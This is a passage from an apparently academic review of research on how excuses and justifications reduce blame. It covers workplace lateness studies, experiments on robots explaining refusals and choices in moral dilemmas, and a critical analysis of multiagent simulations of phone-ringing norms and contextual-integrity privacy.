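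*How Can Explanations Be Used to Foster Organizational Justice?* (Bobocel and Zdaniuk, 2005) lists the responses the meta-analysis counted. Cooperation included motivation, performance and helping beyond one's duties. Retaliation included theft, complaints, anger, blame and stress, and withdrawal included absence and resignation. Some of these, such as a complaint against a manager, are sanctions in the ordinary sense, but others are feelings the manager may never hear about. A strong effect on "retaliation" therefore doesn't necessarily mean that employees who heard an explanation stole or complained less.

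Researchers have ranked replies to an accusation by how much they calm a conflict, with apologies first, then excuses, justifications and denials. Excuses may work better than justifications because they don't require the listener to see the event differently. If a manager tells an employee who has lost her bonus that head office made the decision, he is giving an excuse, and she may accept it while still thinking the cut was bad. If he tells her that the cut was good for the company, he is asking her to stop thinking of it as bad. In this literature, justifications also include what Bobocel and Zdaniuk call referential accounts, which compare the outcome with a worse one, such as that of a department that lost even more. Few people would find such a comparison as good a reason as a sick father.

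This result favours the view that explanations change how the person is judged. An excuse leaves the norm in place and lowers only the speaker's responsibility. If explanations worked mainly by showing that another norm applied, justifications should have done at least as well as excuses, since they appeal to other norms and values. The comparison puts justifications at a slight disadvantage, though, because the employees themselves lost out from the decision. Alice's colleagues lost only half a minute of a meeting, so they can more easily agree that she did the right thing.

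Another weakness of many of the field studies is that they asked employees whether someone had adequately explained a decision, not what the explanation was. Employees who trust their manager may rate both the explanation and the decision favourably, so the ratings would correlate even if the explanation had changed nobody's mind. Experiments avoid this problem. Bobocel and Zdaniuk describe one in which business students read about a manager's questionable conduct, and those who also read an excuse thought the manager fairer.

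The evidence is weaker when a manager decides on the sanction for a subordinate who is at fault. In two studies by Wood and Mitchell (1981), nursing supervisors appraised subordinates who had performed poorly. Supervisors were less punitive after an apology in one study but not in the other.

Listeners also seem to care how good an excuse is. *Explanations*, a study of customers after a service failure, found that excuses and apologies satisfied people more than justifications did, but only when customers thought the explanation was good. The empty reason in the copier study may therefore be a poor guide to how people respond once something has gone wrong for them.

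### Late for a meeting

Mroz and Allen (2019), in *To Excuse or Not to Excuse*, studied a deviation much closer to Alice's. They showed 558 employed people one of 12 videos in which four colleagues wait for a fifth, who arrives ten minutes late. Depending on the video, she gives an excuse, apologises or doesn't mention being late. Participants imagined they were at the meeting, then rated how well she probably did her job compared with other employees and how likely they would be to help her, for instance by going over their notes with her.

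| What the latecomer did | Expected work performance (1 to 5) | Willingness to help (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave an excuse | 2.84 | 3.75 |
| Apologised | 2.73 | 3.49 |
| Said nothing about it | 2.61 | 3.40 |

The excuse did better than silence on both measures by about a third of a standard deviation, a modest effect. The apology alone was not clearly better than silence on either measure.

Mroz and Allen argue that a latecomer who says nothing breaks two norms, being on time and acknowledging a lapse. This fits the idea that good manners explain the copier result, since even an empty reason acknowledges that the speaker is asking for something. But acknowledgement can't be the whole explanation, because an apology helped less than an excuse even though it acknowledges the lapse at least as clearly.

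The videos also presented the woman as either always late or rarely late. Under the path model of blame, an excuse should help a habitual offender less, because people expect her to have dealt with the cause. Consistent with this, an excuse raised average expected performance by about 0.3 points if she was rarely late and about 0.2 if she was always late, but a difference that small could easily be chance. Being always late lowered her expected performance by about half a point, so a habitual latecomer with an excuse scored about 2.6, below the 2.8 of a woman who was rarely late and said nothing.

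So an excuse still had an effect despite repetition, but repetition had a larger one. However, each participant saw only one meeting and heard at most one excuse, so they did not have to decide whether to believe the same story for the fifth week running, as Alice's colleagues would.

In some versions, the waiting colleagues complained about the latecomer. The complaints slightly lowered her expected performance, from 2.78 to 2.67, but did not reliably change participants' willingness to help her or how much an excuse helped.

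In their second study, Mroz and Allen asked people about the last meeting they had attended. In 223 cases, someone had come late. Participants rated the work of late colleagues higher if they had given an excuse (3.68 versus 3.28), after adjustment for how well they knew the person and how relevant the meeting was. In these real meetings, an apology followed about 71% of excuses. An apology increased participants' willingness to help most when it came with an excuse, but this pattern disappeared without the adjustments.

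Both studies measured opinions of the latecomer, not whether people thought coming late was wrong, so they support the first view without testing it against the second. Mroz and Allen's example of an "excuse" is someone who comes late because a parent has suddenly fallen ill, and they expect observers to think the lateness "morally justified". Austin would call this a justification, so some of the benefit that this literature credits to "excuses" may come from justifications.

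### Making the punisher pay

Rating someone costs nothing, so ratings are a weak substitute for sanctions. Economists and psychologists address this problem with laboratory games. The review *Punishment* describes how a player in these games can pay a small sum to impose a larger fine on someone else, and reports that people are willing to do so even when they were not the victim. A player who gives up her own money presumably wants the other person to lose some.

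The basic game is about money and gives the offender no chance to explain, but adding one would be simple. A player who has kept more than a fair share could send a message, such as "I misread the instructions" (an excuse) or "I gave the difference to someone who had nothing" (a justification), or send nothing. The others would then decide whether to pay to fine that player.

Such a game would show whether people who report less anger also punish less. It could also test the sceptic's calculation, because the experimenters would know which messages were true. If players could pay to check a message, and liars who were caught paid an extra fine, lying should become rare once checks are frequent enough.

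### Do people blame robots at all?

An explanation can reduce the blame on a robot only if people are willing to blame it. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) tested this with a dilemma in a coal mine. A train carrying four miners has lost its brakes and will hit a wall. A repairman, or a repair robot in other versions, can switch the train to a side track, where it will kill one miner who is wearing a headset and can't hear it. Participants first judged whether switching the train was permissible. They then learned what the repairman or robot had done and rated how much blame he or it deserved.

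In the first Japanese experiment, 39 of the 240 people who read about the robot (16%) rejected it as a target of moral judgement, writing, for example, that it was only a robot or that its designers were to blame. The average across three earlier American studies was 32%. Most people apparently treat a robot as something that can do wrong, but a sizeable minority do not. A robot's explanation can hardly reduce how much people blame it if they already blame the manufacturer instead.

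In both countries, participants blamed a robot more than a human for leaving the train on its course. Komatsu and colleagues suggest that people can easily imagine why a man would be reluctant to kill someone, but find it harder to imagine a robot's reasons. If they are right, a robot has more need to explain itself than a person does. The experiments could not test this because the robot in the mine gave no explanation.

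### What should a robot say when it refuses?

A robot that refuses a command also breaks a norm, since people expect machines to do as they are told. In *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, Hanson, Briggs and colleagues asked 97 Americans which reason for a refusal they would like to hear. In their videos, a small humanoid robot called Nao stands between two people, one of whom is asleep. The other person tells it to push, drop or throw a cup onto the sleeper. The cup is empty, full of water or full of hot coffee. Participants knew from the start that the robot is bad at pushing things, worse at dropping them and nearly incapable of throwing them.

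Each participant saw three of the nine commands. After each one, they watched four possible refusals and chose the one they preferred, which gave 291 choices in total.

| What the robot's refusal included | Example | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|
| A norm | It would cause harm, and that would be really wrong | 132 |
| A norm and a limit on its abilities | It would be wrong, and the throw would certainly miss | 126 |
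| A limit on its abilities | The throw would certainly miss | 13 |
| No reason | "I cannot do that" | 20 |

About 89% of the choices included a norm. In Austin's terms, "I would miss" is an excuse for not obeying, and "it would be wrong" is a justification. People here overwhelmingly wanted the justification, although excuses had done better in the meta-analysis. As Hanson and colleagues point out, a robot that mentions only its weak arms implies that it would have thrown the coffee if it could. One participant wrote that "its ability to throw things should not be the decisive factor". Some of those who wanted both reasons hoped that hearing about the robot's limits would stop the person from asking again.

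Severity made little difference to how often participants' choices included a norm. Participants rated throwing hot coffee as much worse than throwing an empty cup, averaging 6.5 and 4.7 out of 7 for wrongness, but 90 of 97 choices included a norm for the coffee and 84 of 97 did for the empty cup. Most people thought even the mildest command was wrong, so the study doesn't show what they would want from a robot that refused a harmless or debatable request.

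The figures also look more precise than they are, because the 291 choices came from 97 people who each chose three times, but the analysis counted every choice separately. More importantly, participants watched a robot refuse somebody else. Onlookers may like hearing a robot tell a bully that he is in the wrong, but the bully himself might well prefer it to say that its arms are too weak.

Participants' preference for explanations that cite a norm supports the view that people use explanations to learn which norm applied. A limit on the robot's abilities would be enough to show that it was not at fault for disobeying. But participants wanted to know what the robot would do without that limit, and they could learn that only from a norm.

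### Justifying a choice the listener thinks wrong

The explanations people prefer may not be the ones that lower their blame. Hanson and colleagues summarise an experiment by Malle and Phillips (2023) on robots in dilemmas where acting and not acting might both violate a norm. Robots that justified their choice by a moral principle kept people's trust and received less blame. Explanations that correctly stated what caused the choice but cited no norm did not have these benefits. In the mine, a causal explanation might be "I switched the train because its brakes had failed." A justification would add that the robot has a duty to save as many lives as it can.

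*The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments on robots in such conflicts, with 3,596 participants in total. Justifications again reduced moral disapproval and restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness more than bare explanations did, even when the listener thought the robot had made the wrong choice. According to the paper, people blame the robot for the particular violation but still credit it with being generally able to make trustworthy decisions.

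Suppose Alice's manager hears her explanation and still thinks she should have let the phone ring and put the client before her father. But he has learned that she weighs one duty against another and doesn't ignore meetings on a whim, so he can go on trusting her with clients even though he is cross about the call.

The finding is hard to reconcile with the simple form of the second view. A listener who still thinks the robot chose wrongly has not accepted that another norm took priority, yet the justification helped anyway. The first view explains this better, because the listener's opinion of the robot improved while his opinion about the norm didn't change. But the first view still has to explain why the justification needed a norm, since both robots in the mine would have acted on purpose and for a reason. Perhaps people take the norm as a sign of what the robot will do in other situations,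 which a remark about failed brakes doesn't reveal.

Supporters of a public test can also cite some of this evidence. Participants who disagreed with the robot's choice seem to have treated it as weakly justifiable in Gert's sense, since they kept their own opinion but accepted that a decent agent might have the robot's reason. These experiments give little support to the sceptic, because participants had no particular reason to suspect that the robot had made up its justification.

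The meta-analysis by Shaw and colleagues found that excuses work better than justifications, but the robot experiments compared justifications with bare explanations, so the results don't necessarily conflict. A robot that has weighed two outcomes and picked one also can't easily excuse itself by claiming that it had no choice.

What a robot says can also make things worse. In *Would You Trust Me Now?*, Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf had people work with a robot that let them down through either incompetence or a lack of integrity. The robot then apologised, denied the fault or offered compensation. Integrity failures damaged moral trust more, while competence failures damaged trust in the robot's performance. After either kind of failure, a denial made people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation did. Research on human conflicts also ranks denials last.

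### Reasons that only a human could give

An explanation also has to suit whoever gives it. Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch, in *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, studied offers that seem too generous, such as a cookie that comes with two dollars. People who get such an offer without a sufficient reason tend to imagine hidden risks or bad intentions, called phantom costs. In earlier experiments, both humans and robots had explained the offer by saying that they had eaten cookies with friends, which is an odd explanation for a robot to give.

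Lebrun and colleagues repeated the experiment and measured how plausible people found the reason. When the reason seemed implausible coming from a robot, people were more suspicious, trusted the robot less and were less willing to accept its overgenerous offer. Such an offer breaks no obvious norm, but it is unexpected and calls for an explanation.

This is further evidence against the idea that any reason will do, although two dollars and a cookie are hardly a larger stake than five photocopied pages. People may accept an empty reason because it is harmless, but become alert when a reason is strange. This should reassure the sceptic only a little, since a competent liar will choose an ordinary-sounding reason like Alice's "my father is ill", which is plausible whether or not it is true.

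A robot that took a call in the same meeting could not use those words. It would have to say whose call it was and why that person mattered more than the people in the room.

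## Do explanations refine a norm or dissolve it? Evidence from simulated societies

An experiment can show how people react to one explanation, but not how the meeting norm changes after a team has accepted a hundred. The norm might gain an exception for urgent calls, as the second view predicts, or fade until everyone answers every call, as the sceptic expects. Watching real teams for that long would be slow, so some computer scientists have simulated thousands of calls in societies of software agents.

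### A society of ringing phones

Poros, a system by Ajmeri and colleagues, simulates 250 or 1,000 agents that each decide whether their user's phone rings. The users move between homes, parties, meetings, a library and an emergency room, staying about 60 time steps in each place. Each user has family, friends and coworkers, and treats everyone else as a stranger. Calls are either urgent or casual.

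All agents start with the same norms. They answer calls at home, at parties and in the emergency room, and ignore them in meetings and in the library. They also answer any call from family, friends or coworkers, but answer strangers only if the call is urgent. These norms conflict when Alice's father rings during a meeting, and the agents have to work out which one to follow.

Each call gives a payoff to the caller, the person called and the neighbours (the people within earshot). The researchers chose these payoffs by hand.

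| Who gets the payoff | Situation | Answering | Ignoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person called | Casual call from family, a friend or a coworker | 0.5 | 0 |
| Person called | Urgent call from family, a friend or a coworker | 1 | −0.5 |
| Person called | Casual call from a stranger | 0 | 0.25 |
| Person called | Urgent call from a stranger | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Caller | Casual call | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Caller | Urgent call | 1 | −1 |
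| Neighbour | Meeting or library | −1 | 1 |
| Neighbour | Party | −0.33 | 0.67 |
| Neighbour | Home | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| Neighbour | Emergency room | 1 | −1 |

Two measures summarise how well a society does. Social experience combines the payoffs of everyone a call affects, and agents can give some people's payoffs more weight than others'. Social cohesion is the share of actions that affected observers see as complying with the norm.

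Ajmeri and colleagues compare three types of agent:

- **Fixed agents** keep the starting norms. They toss a coin when two norms conflict, and sanction whatever looks to them like a deviation.
- **Sanctioning agents** learn from the sanctions they receive, and choose the action with the higher payoff when norms conflict. They still judge everyone else by the starting norms.
- **Poros agents** reveal their context when they act, and consider the context that others reveal before they sanction.

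Suppose Alice and Ben, who both have Poros agents, are in a meeting when Alice's father calls her urgently. Alice's agent keeps a record of earlier calls, including the circumstances and the sanctions that followed. It fits a linear regression to this record to predict which action will give the best social experience, and lets the phone ring. It then tells the other agents in the room that the caller is family and the call is urgent. Ben's agent works out whether it would also have let the phone ring for an urgent family call in a meeting. If so, it counts the action as compliant; otherwise, it sanctions Alice's agent. The call, the context and the sanctions go into the record.

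This procedure is close to the second view, because Ben's agent estimates only whether answering was right in Alice's situation, not how much she is to blame. But the agent's standard is what it would have done itself, whether or not anyone could defend that choice, so the procedure is not a public test.

The main results come from "pragmatic" societies, whose agents give everyone's payoff equal weight. The table shows a society of 1,000 agents in large circles of about 50.

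| Agent type | Social experience | Social cohesion |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.56 | 52.7% |
| Sanctioning | 1.21 | 63.5% |
| Poros | 2.19 | 83.2% |

The three types scored the same for the first 1,000 of the 3,000 steps, because the learners also began with the fixed norms. Their scores diverged once the learners had enough experience to act on. Societies with fewer agents or smaller circles gave nearly identical results.

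The advantage was much smaller in "considerate" societies, whose agents give more weight to their neighbours' payoffs than to their own. There, Poros agents reached a social experience of −0.14 and a cohesion of 48.4%, compared with −0.33 and 41.3% for Sanctioning agents. Both types had lower cohesion than the pragmatic societies' Fixed agents, which learn nothing. Ajmeri and colleagues explain that considerate agents ignore calls they should have answered.

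The payoffs show how this can happen. If Alice answers her father's urgent call, she and he gain 1 each and a neighbour loses 1. If she ignores it, they lose 1.5 between them and the neighbour gains 1. When the neighbour's payoff has a weight of w and the others have a weight of 1, answering is better only if

2 − w > −1.5 + w,

which means that w has to be below 1.75. An agent that counts the neighbour twice will therefore let the father's call go unanswered. These agents are considerate towards the people in the room, but not towards the people trying to reach them.

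In selfish societies, where agents give most weight to their own payoffs, Poros agents did almost as well as in pragmatic ones, scoring 2.13 and 82.0%. They tended to answer every call.

### Agents that explain themselves with rules

A Poros agent predicts payoffs from past calls and never states a norm, so an outsider would have to infer its norms from its behaviour. In *Socially Intelligent Genetic Agents for the Emergence of Explicit Norms* (Agrawal, Ajmeri and Singh, 2022), the agents write their norms as if-then rules, such as "if the call is urgent, ring", and can send these rules to each other as explanations.

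They adapted a method called a learning classifier system, which evolves a set of rules by trial and error. When a call comes in, an agent goes through these steps:

1. It finds all of its rules whose conditions fit the situation. If they suggest too few actions, it makes up a new rule from randomly chosen features of the situation.
2. It adds up the rewards that the rules predict for each action, giving more weight to rules that have predicted accurately. It usually takes the action with the higher total, but sometimes acts at random to explore.
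3. It updates the rules that supported the chosen action. If a rule predicted a reward of p and the agent received r, the new prediction is p + β(r − p), where β is 0.1.
4. Once these rules have had enough use, it breeds new ones from the most successful, by swapping their conditions and adding or removing some at random.
5. It merges a specific rule into a more general one if the general one predicts better. "If the call is urgent and from a friend, ring" may disappear into "if the call is urgent, ring".

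For instance, suppose the rule "if a family member calls, ring" predicts a reward of 1, but everyone in the meeting scowls and the agent gets 0. The prediction then drops to 0.9. After twenty such meetings, the rule has lost most of its value.

An agent's explanation consists of the rules that supported its action. Suppose Alice's agent answers her father's urgent call and sends two rules, "ring for urgent calls" and "ring for family". Ben's agent has the first rule but not the second, so it compares only the first with its own rule about meetings. If the urgent-call rule is worth more to it, it does not sanction Alice. Without an explanation, it would have considered only the meeting rule and sanctioned her.

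Ben's agent therefore gives no weight to a rule it doesn't already have, however good a reason it might be. Observers in this design also can't copy a rule from an explanation. By explaining, Alice mainly shows Ben which of his own norms apply to her situation. If he later starts answering family calls, his agent must have found that rule itself and learned that following it brings rewards.

Agrawal and colleagues compared agents that explain themselves with agents that learn rules in the same way but stay silent and accept the sanction. They ran each simulation eight times for 10,000 steps. In their pragmatic society, explanations raised cohesion from 55.65% to 88.81%.

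| Society | Whose payoffs the agents weigh | Cohesion, silent | Cohesion, explaining | Experience, silent | Experience, explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Everyone's equally | 55.65% | 88.81% | 1.21 | 1.94 |
| Selfish | Only their own | 49.20% | 68.46% | 1.10 | 1.55 |
| Considerate | Only other people's | 69.72% | 77.48% | 0.97 | 1.93 |
| Mixed | Half the agents pragmatic, a quarter selfish, a quarter considerate | 57.55% | 77.69% | 1.12 | 1.76 |

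The effect sizes make these differences look even more impressive than they are. For cohesion in the pragmatic society, Agrawal and colleagues report a Cohen's d of 111, when anything above 0.8 counts as large. Cohen's d divides the difference by the variation between runs, and repeated runs of one program hardly vary. The high value is evidence that the simulation's result is repeatable, but not that explanations would matter this much to people.

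### "Always ring"

In these simulations, a norm counts as having emerged when more than 90% of agents comply with it. The table shows which norms emerged in each society.

| Society | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Ring if the call is urgent, if it comes from a colleague, a relative or a friend, or if you are at home or in the emergency room | Always ring |
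| Selfish | Ring if the call is urgent; ignore casual calls from strangers | The same |
| Considerate | Ring for urgent calls at home or in the emergency room; ignore casual calls from strangers | Ring for urgent calls; ring for casual calls |
| Mixed | Five rules for ringing, some of which depend on the place | Ring for urgent calls and for calls from people you know |

Ajmeri and colleagues suggested that Alice's explanation could refine the norm, so that people ignore calls in meetings unless they are urgent. In the pragmatic society, explanations instead produced a norm with no conditions, which 91.2% of agents followed. The considerate society reached the same result with two rules. Meetings no longer had a norm about phones, although every explanation was honest. This seems to confirm the sceptic's second complaint, that accepting exceptions weakens a norm even when everyone tells the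 truth.

Agrawal and colleagues see this outcome as an improvement. Agents that don't explain themselves have to be cautious because neighbours punish them harshly for ringing. When agents do explain, neighbours accept the explanation, and "always ring" gives callers a better experience. On this reading, the meeting norm was too restrictive and the society was right to drop it.

But "always ring" is not the best norm, even by the simulation's own payoffs. Agrawal and colleagues changed the payoffs for casual calls from strangers, so that the person called loses 1.5 by answering and gains 1.5 by ignoring the call. Suppose such a call comes during a meeting. In a society that expects people to ignore it, ignoring it is worth 1.5 to her, −0.5 to the caller and 1 to a neighbour, for a total of 2. In a society that expects people to answer it, answering is worth −1.5, 0.5 and 1, for a total of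 0. A rule to ring for everything except casual calls from strangers would therefore have done better than "always ring". The selfish society kept this distinction, and so did the mixed one, because some of its members were selfish. These more specific rules came from differences between the agents, since the pragmatic agents explained themselves just as much and ended up with a cruder norm.

The contrast with the silent society is also smaller than it looks. Taken literally, the six rules of the silent pragmatic society cover every call except a stranger's casual call received in a meeting, in the library or at a party. None of them refers to meetings. An agent may have further rules that fewer than 90% of the others share, so its behaviour could still differ in some cases. But the norms that emerged don't show that explanations destroyed a meeting norm that silence preserved. The list for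 the explaining society also omits some rules, because Agrawal and colleagues left out those that "always ring" already covers, such as "ring for urgent calls".

The 33-percentage-point difference in cohesion between these two societies is odd if they behaved almost alike. The result in the selfish societies is even stranger, because explanations raised cohesion by 19 points even though the same norms emerged with and without them, followed by the same shares of agents. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that acceptance can improve the scores without changing the norms. They point out that selfish neighbours accept selfish actions because they would have done the same.

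### How much of the gain is built in?

The scores can rise without any change in behaviour because of how both simulations calculate neighbours' payoffs. When an agent gives no explanation, a neighbour's payoff depends on the place, and is −1 if a phone rings in a meeting. When the agent explains itself, the payoff depends on whether the neighbour would have done the same. In a meeting, it is +1 if so and −1 if not. An accepted explanation therefore changes the neighbour's payoff for the same interruption from −1 to +1.

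Take a friend's casual call in a meeting. The table adds up the payoffs of the person called, the caller and one neighbour.

| | Person called | Caller | Neighbour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default: answering | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Default: ignoring | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Neighbour would accept answering: answering | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Neighbour would accept answering: ignoring | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 |

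By default, ignoring the call scores 0.5 and answering it scores 0. If the neighbour would have answered, answering scores 2.0 and ignoring scores −1.5. The neighbour now loses 1 when the call goes unanswered, as though he wanted it answered. Nothing else has changed, and a friend wanting to chat is no better a reason to answer than before.

In Alice's case, by contrast, answering her father's urgent call is worth 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 by default, and ignoring it is worth −0.5 − 1 + 1 = −0.5. A pragmatic agent should therefore answer the call even if it can't explain itself and everyone scowls. So in meetings, explanations change what the agent should do only when the reason is poor, though they also improve the score when the reason is good.

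The agents' judgements are circular. Ben's agent accepts an answered call if it would have answered too, and it would have answered if it expected others to accept that. A team therefore has no reason to change, whether everyone expects phones to stay silent or to ring. But a team that expects ringing scores 2.0 on each casual call from a friend, while one that expects silence scores only 0.5, so agents that look for high scores are likely to end up answering.

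A rough calculation suggests how much this matters for Poros. Suppose half of all calls are urgent, callers are equally likely to be relatives, friends, coworkers or strangers, and people spend equal time in each of the five places. Ajmeri and colleagues don't report these shares. Suppose also that social experience is the sum of the payoffs to the person called, the caller and one average neighbour. They describe it as an average, but it must be some kind of sum, because some of their scores are above 2 and no single payoff is above 1. A society that answered every call would then score about 1.24 with the default payoffs, and about 2.24 if neighbours accepted every answer. The reported scores are 1.21 for Sanctioning agents and 2.19 for Poros agents.

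The close match is partly luck, because a different share of urgent calls would move both figures up or down together. But the gap between them would remain 1.0, close to the reported gaps of 0.92 to 1.03 in the four pragmatic societies. The best possible behaviour under the default payoffs would score only about 1.39 in this calculation. If these assumptions are roughly right, Sanctioning agents could not have scored close to Poros agents however well they learned. The change in payoffs alone is large enough to explain the result, although this doesn't prove that the two types behaved alike.

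Some change in payoffs is plausible. The man who answered his pregnant wife's call got friendly remarks, and people do seem to mind an interruption less once they understand it. But the complete reversal is much larger than experiments with people would suggest. In Mroz and Allen's study, for instance, an excuse only modestly improved people's opinion of a latecomer. Alice's colleagues may feel sorry about her father and still have been distracted by the interruption.

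The payoffs also favour answering because an explanation can reduce the harm of ringing but not the harm of an unanswered call. Someone who ignores a call can explain that she was in a meeting, and a Poros agent does reveal its place to the caller. But only the neighbours' payoffs depend on whether they accept the explanation, so a caller who gets no answer loses just as much even if he understands why.

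### What a fairer comparison would change

The simplest improvement would be to model the disturbance separately from the disapproval. A ringing phone would then disturb a neighbour however good the reason, and an accepted explanation would remove only his disapproval. Suppose an accepted answer is worth x to the neighbour and ignoring the call is worth 1 to him. For the friend's casual call, answering then gives 1 + x and ignoring gives 0.5, so answering is better only if x is above −0.5. An explanation would therefore have to remove more than half of the neighbour's loss to change what the agent should do. If it removed less, the team would keep ignoring casual calls while answering urgent ones from relatives, which is the exception that Ajmeri and colleagues had in mind.

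The number of neighbours would matter too. If each person in the meeting counted separately, two colleagues would outweigh the father's urgent call, by 0.5 to 0 under the default payoffs. The simulations seem to treat the whole room as roughly one person. *Engineering Multiagent Systems for Ethics Aware and Privacy Respecting Social Computing*, Ajmeri's dissertation, which retells the Poros study, also notes that maximising social experience may not lead to fairness. The total can be high even if the same people are always disturbed.

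Comparing Poros and Sanctioning agents is also a problem because they differ in how they judge others as well as in whether they explain. A Sanctioning agent may learn to answer urgent calls in meetings, but it still punishes others for doing so because it judges them by the starting norms. A Poros agent judges others by what it has learned. Some of the gain in cohesion may come from dropping this double standard, which agents could do without exchanging explanations. A third group of agents that judge by what they have learned but give no explanations would show how large that part is.

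Explaining agents also receive more information than silent ones, which itself helps them learn. The same research group dealt with this problem in *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024), a simulation of a pandemic where infected agents should stay at home. Healthy agents who meet infected agents in public can force them into quarantine, tell them what the penalty would be, or hint at displeasure by being cold. The researchers adjusted how often each reaction occurs so that agents in the societies they compared received similar amounts of information. Norms emerged faster with hints, and agents suffered fewer negative sanctions.

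These messages go from the observer to the offender, so the study doesn't test explanations, but its method would suit the phone simulations. Silent agents could receive an equal number of messages that contain no reason, like "I have to make copies" at the photocopier. If cohesion rose as much as it did with explanations, their content would have contributed nothing.

No agent in these simulations lies, so the simulations cannot test the sceptic's first complaint, about false claims. Ajmeri and colleagues propose studying white lies, such as a father's claim that his son is in hospital when he is in drug rehabilitation. Assuming honesty is common in this field. Tzeng and colleagues assume that every message in their simulated pandemic is honest, and Mashayekhi, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020), in *Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems*, assume that simulated drivers honestly pass on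 their experience to newcomers. Poros agents also reveal their whole context every time, although a person might rather be scowled at than talk about a relative's illness.

### Replications and extensions

Agrawal and colleagues came closest to a replication when they ran Poros agents alongside their own. After 3,000 steps, the two kinds of agent had similar social experience, and cohesion was 74.25% for Poros and 73.77% for the agents with explicit rules. It therefore seems to matter little whether agents reveal the facts or the rules behind their decision. Agrawal and colleagues also repeated their comparison of social experience using the original Poros payoffs and found the same pattern. But those payoffs reward accepted explanations in the same way, so this check could not show whether the reward caused the pattern.

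Cohesion can be usefully compared only within one simulation, not between the two papers. Fixed agents follow the same norms in both papers, yet their cohesion is about 52% in the first and 27% in the second, so the measure or the setting must have changed.

*Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024), a later extension by the group, moves from phones to face masks. It simulates 200 agents, half of whom care about health and half about freedom. When two agents meet, each decides whether to wear a mask and sends its reasons, and the other accepts them if it would have acted the same way. The three simulated societies differ in what agents include in their reasons. Agents give reasons in all three, so the study cannot show whether explaining is better than staying silent.

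Observers accepted 58% of explanations in the two baseline societies and 60% in the society with the new design. They still rejected about two explanations in five, whereas in the phone simulations almost all ringing became acceptable. When the researchers gave agents a mixture of both values, the new design still did slightly better, but its advantage over sharing everything could have been due to chance (p = 0.1).

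The norms that emerged here are more specific than "always ring", and all of them require a mask. The paper's opening example suggests an exception. Bella goes without a mask in an office that is safe from infection, and she convinces a health-minded colleague by explaining that masks give her eczema. But in all three societies, more than 90% of agents adopted a norm that requires a mask in roughly Bella's position, when there is no risk, the agent would rather not wear one, and it meets a health-minded colleague in the office.

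This is some evidence that norms can survive in a society where everyone explains. But the outcome again follows the payoffs. Agents gain by wearing masks in offices and hospitals and lose by wearing them at home, at parties and in the park, and the norms that emerged concern only offices and hospitals. Likewise, the phone payoffs reward answering, and agents ended up answering.

These studies may also use the word "norm" too broadly. By Bicchieri's definition, people follow a social norm because they think others follow it and expect them to do the same. In Agrawal and colleagues' selfish society, agents ignore everyone else's payoffs. They ring for urgent calls because each of them gains by it, and would do so even if nobody else did. Bicchieri would call this a shared habit rather than a social norm, even though more than 90% of agents comply.

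*Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) argues that researchers who run simulations whose agents are large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, have likewise looked at behaviour without measuring the expectations behind it. Its framework measures what agents expect of one another, removes parts of the social mechanism to see which matter, and then adds disruptive agents to test whether the norm holds. A phone simulation could use all three steps. If every agent answered its phone in meetings but still thought that others disapproved, the normative expectations would remain even though no one followed the norm.

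Language models could also reduce the need for handmade payoffs, because they can read an explanation and respond to its content. Some current designs prevent this. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), agents can report each other for violations, which may lead to a ban. The language model that judges whether a violation occurred is told to consider only the actions and the norms, and to assume nothing about the wider context, so it would find Alice guilty. A direct test would be to give that judge her explanation in half of the runs and withhold it in the other half, with no payoff for acceptance built in.

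*PAVE* (2026), which describes language-model agents that can break rules legitimately, points to another gap in earlier studies of such societies. Those studies let enforcement develop and then measured cooperation, but did not check whether compliance recovers after enforcement stops partway through. Similarly, the phone simulations did not check what happens after agents stop accepting explanations. Researchers could test this by letting a society reach "always ring" and then having its agents stop accepting reasons for casual calls. The norm would have dissolved if phones kept ringing in meetings, but if they fell silent again, it had only been suspended while agents accepted the excuses.

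## How much must be revealed, and which values should it appeal to?

Alice's colleagues stopped scowling once she explained, but she had told a room full of people that her father is ill without asking him. The simulated agents faced no penalty for disclosure. Agrawal and colleagues measured the share of contextual facts that an agent withholds, and found it was 0 for Poros agents and about 0.2 for their own. Both kinds performed about equally well, so agents apparently didn't need to reveal every fact.

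Alice might also have managed with less, such as "Sorry, I have to take this." How much she needs to say depends on what her colleagues care about, but she may share details about her father only with people entitled to know them.

### Privacy as a norm about who may learn what

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity treats privacy as a matter of norms. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she argued that people should gather and spread information only in ways that suit the context and obey its norms. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), she lists five things that a complete privacy norm specifies: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is, and the "transmission principle", the condition on which it may pass from sender to recipient.

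In Alice's case, the subject is her father, the sender is Alice, the recipients are her colleagues, and the information is about his health. The transmission principle is probably that he told her in confidence. Changing any of these five can change the verdict. Alice could tell her father's doctor the same thing without wronging anybody, or tell her colleagues if he had said he didn't mind.

Nissenbaum rejects the idea that privacy means secrecy. On her account, sharing information in a way that fits the norms does not reduce privacy, however much it reveals. But people who break norms about sharing information often face surprise, anger or even punishment, as do people who answer phones in meetings. Alice may therefore have broken a second norm while explaining why she broke the first, and the person whose information she shared wasn't there to object.

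*Contextual Integrity for Argumentation-based Privacy Reasoning* (Ogunniye and Kökciyan, 2023) distinguishes norms about what people may reveal about someone in a given context from norms about passing on a third party's information. Ogunniye and Kökciyan design software agents that argue about such norms on their users' behalf and justify their requests. In one example, three colleagues are in a professional and an emergency context at once. The health and safety manager may then see a colleague's mobile information, but the administrative officer may not.

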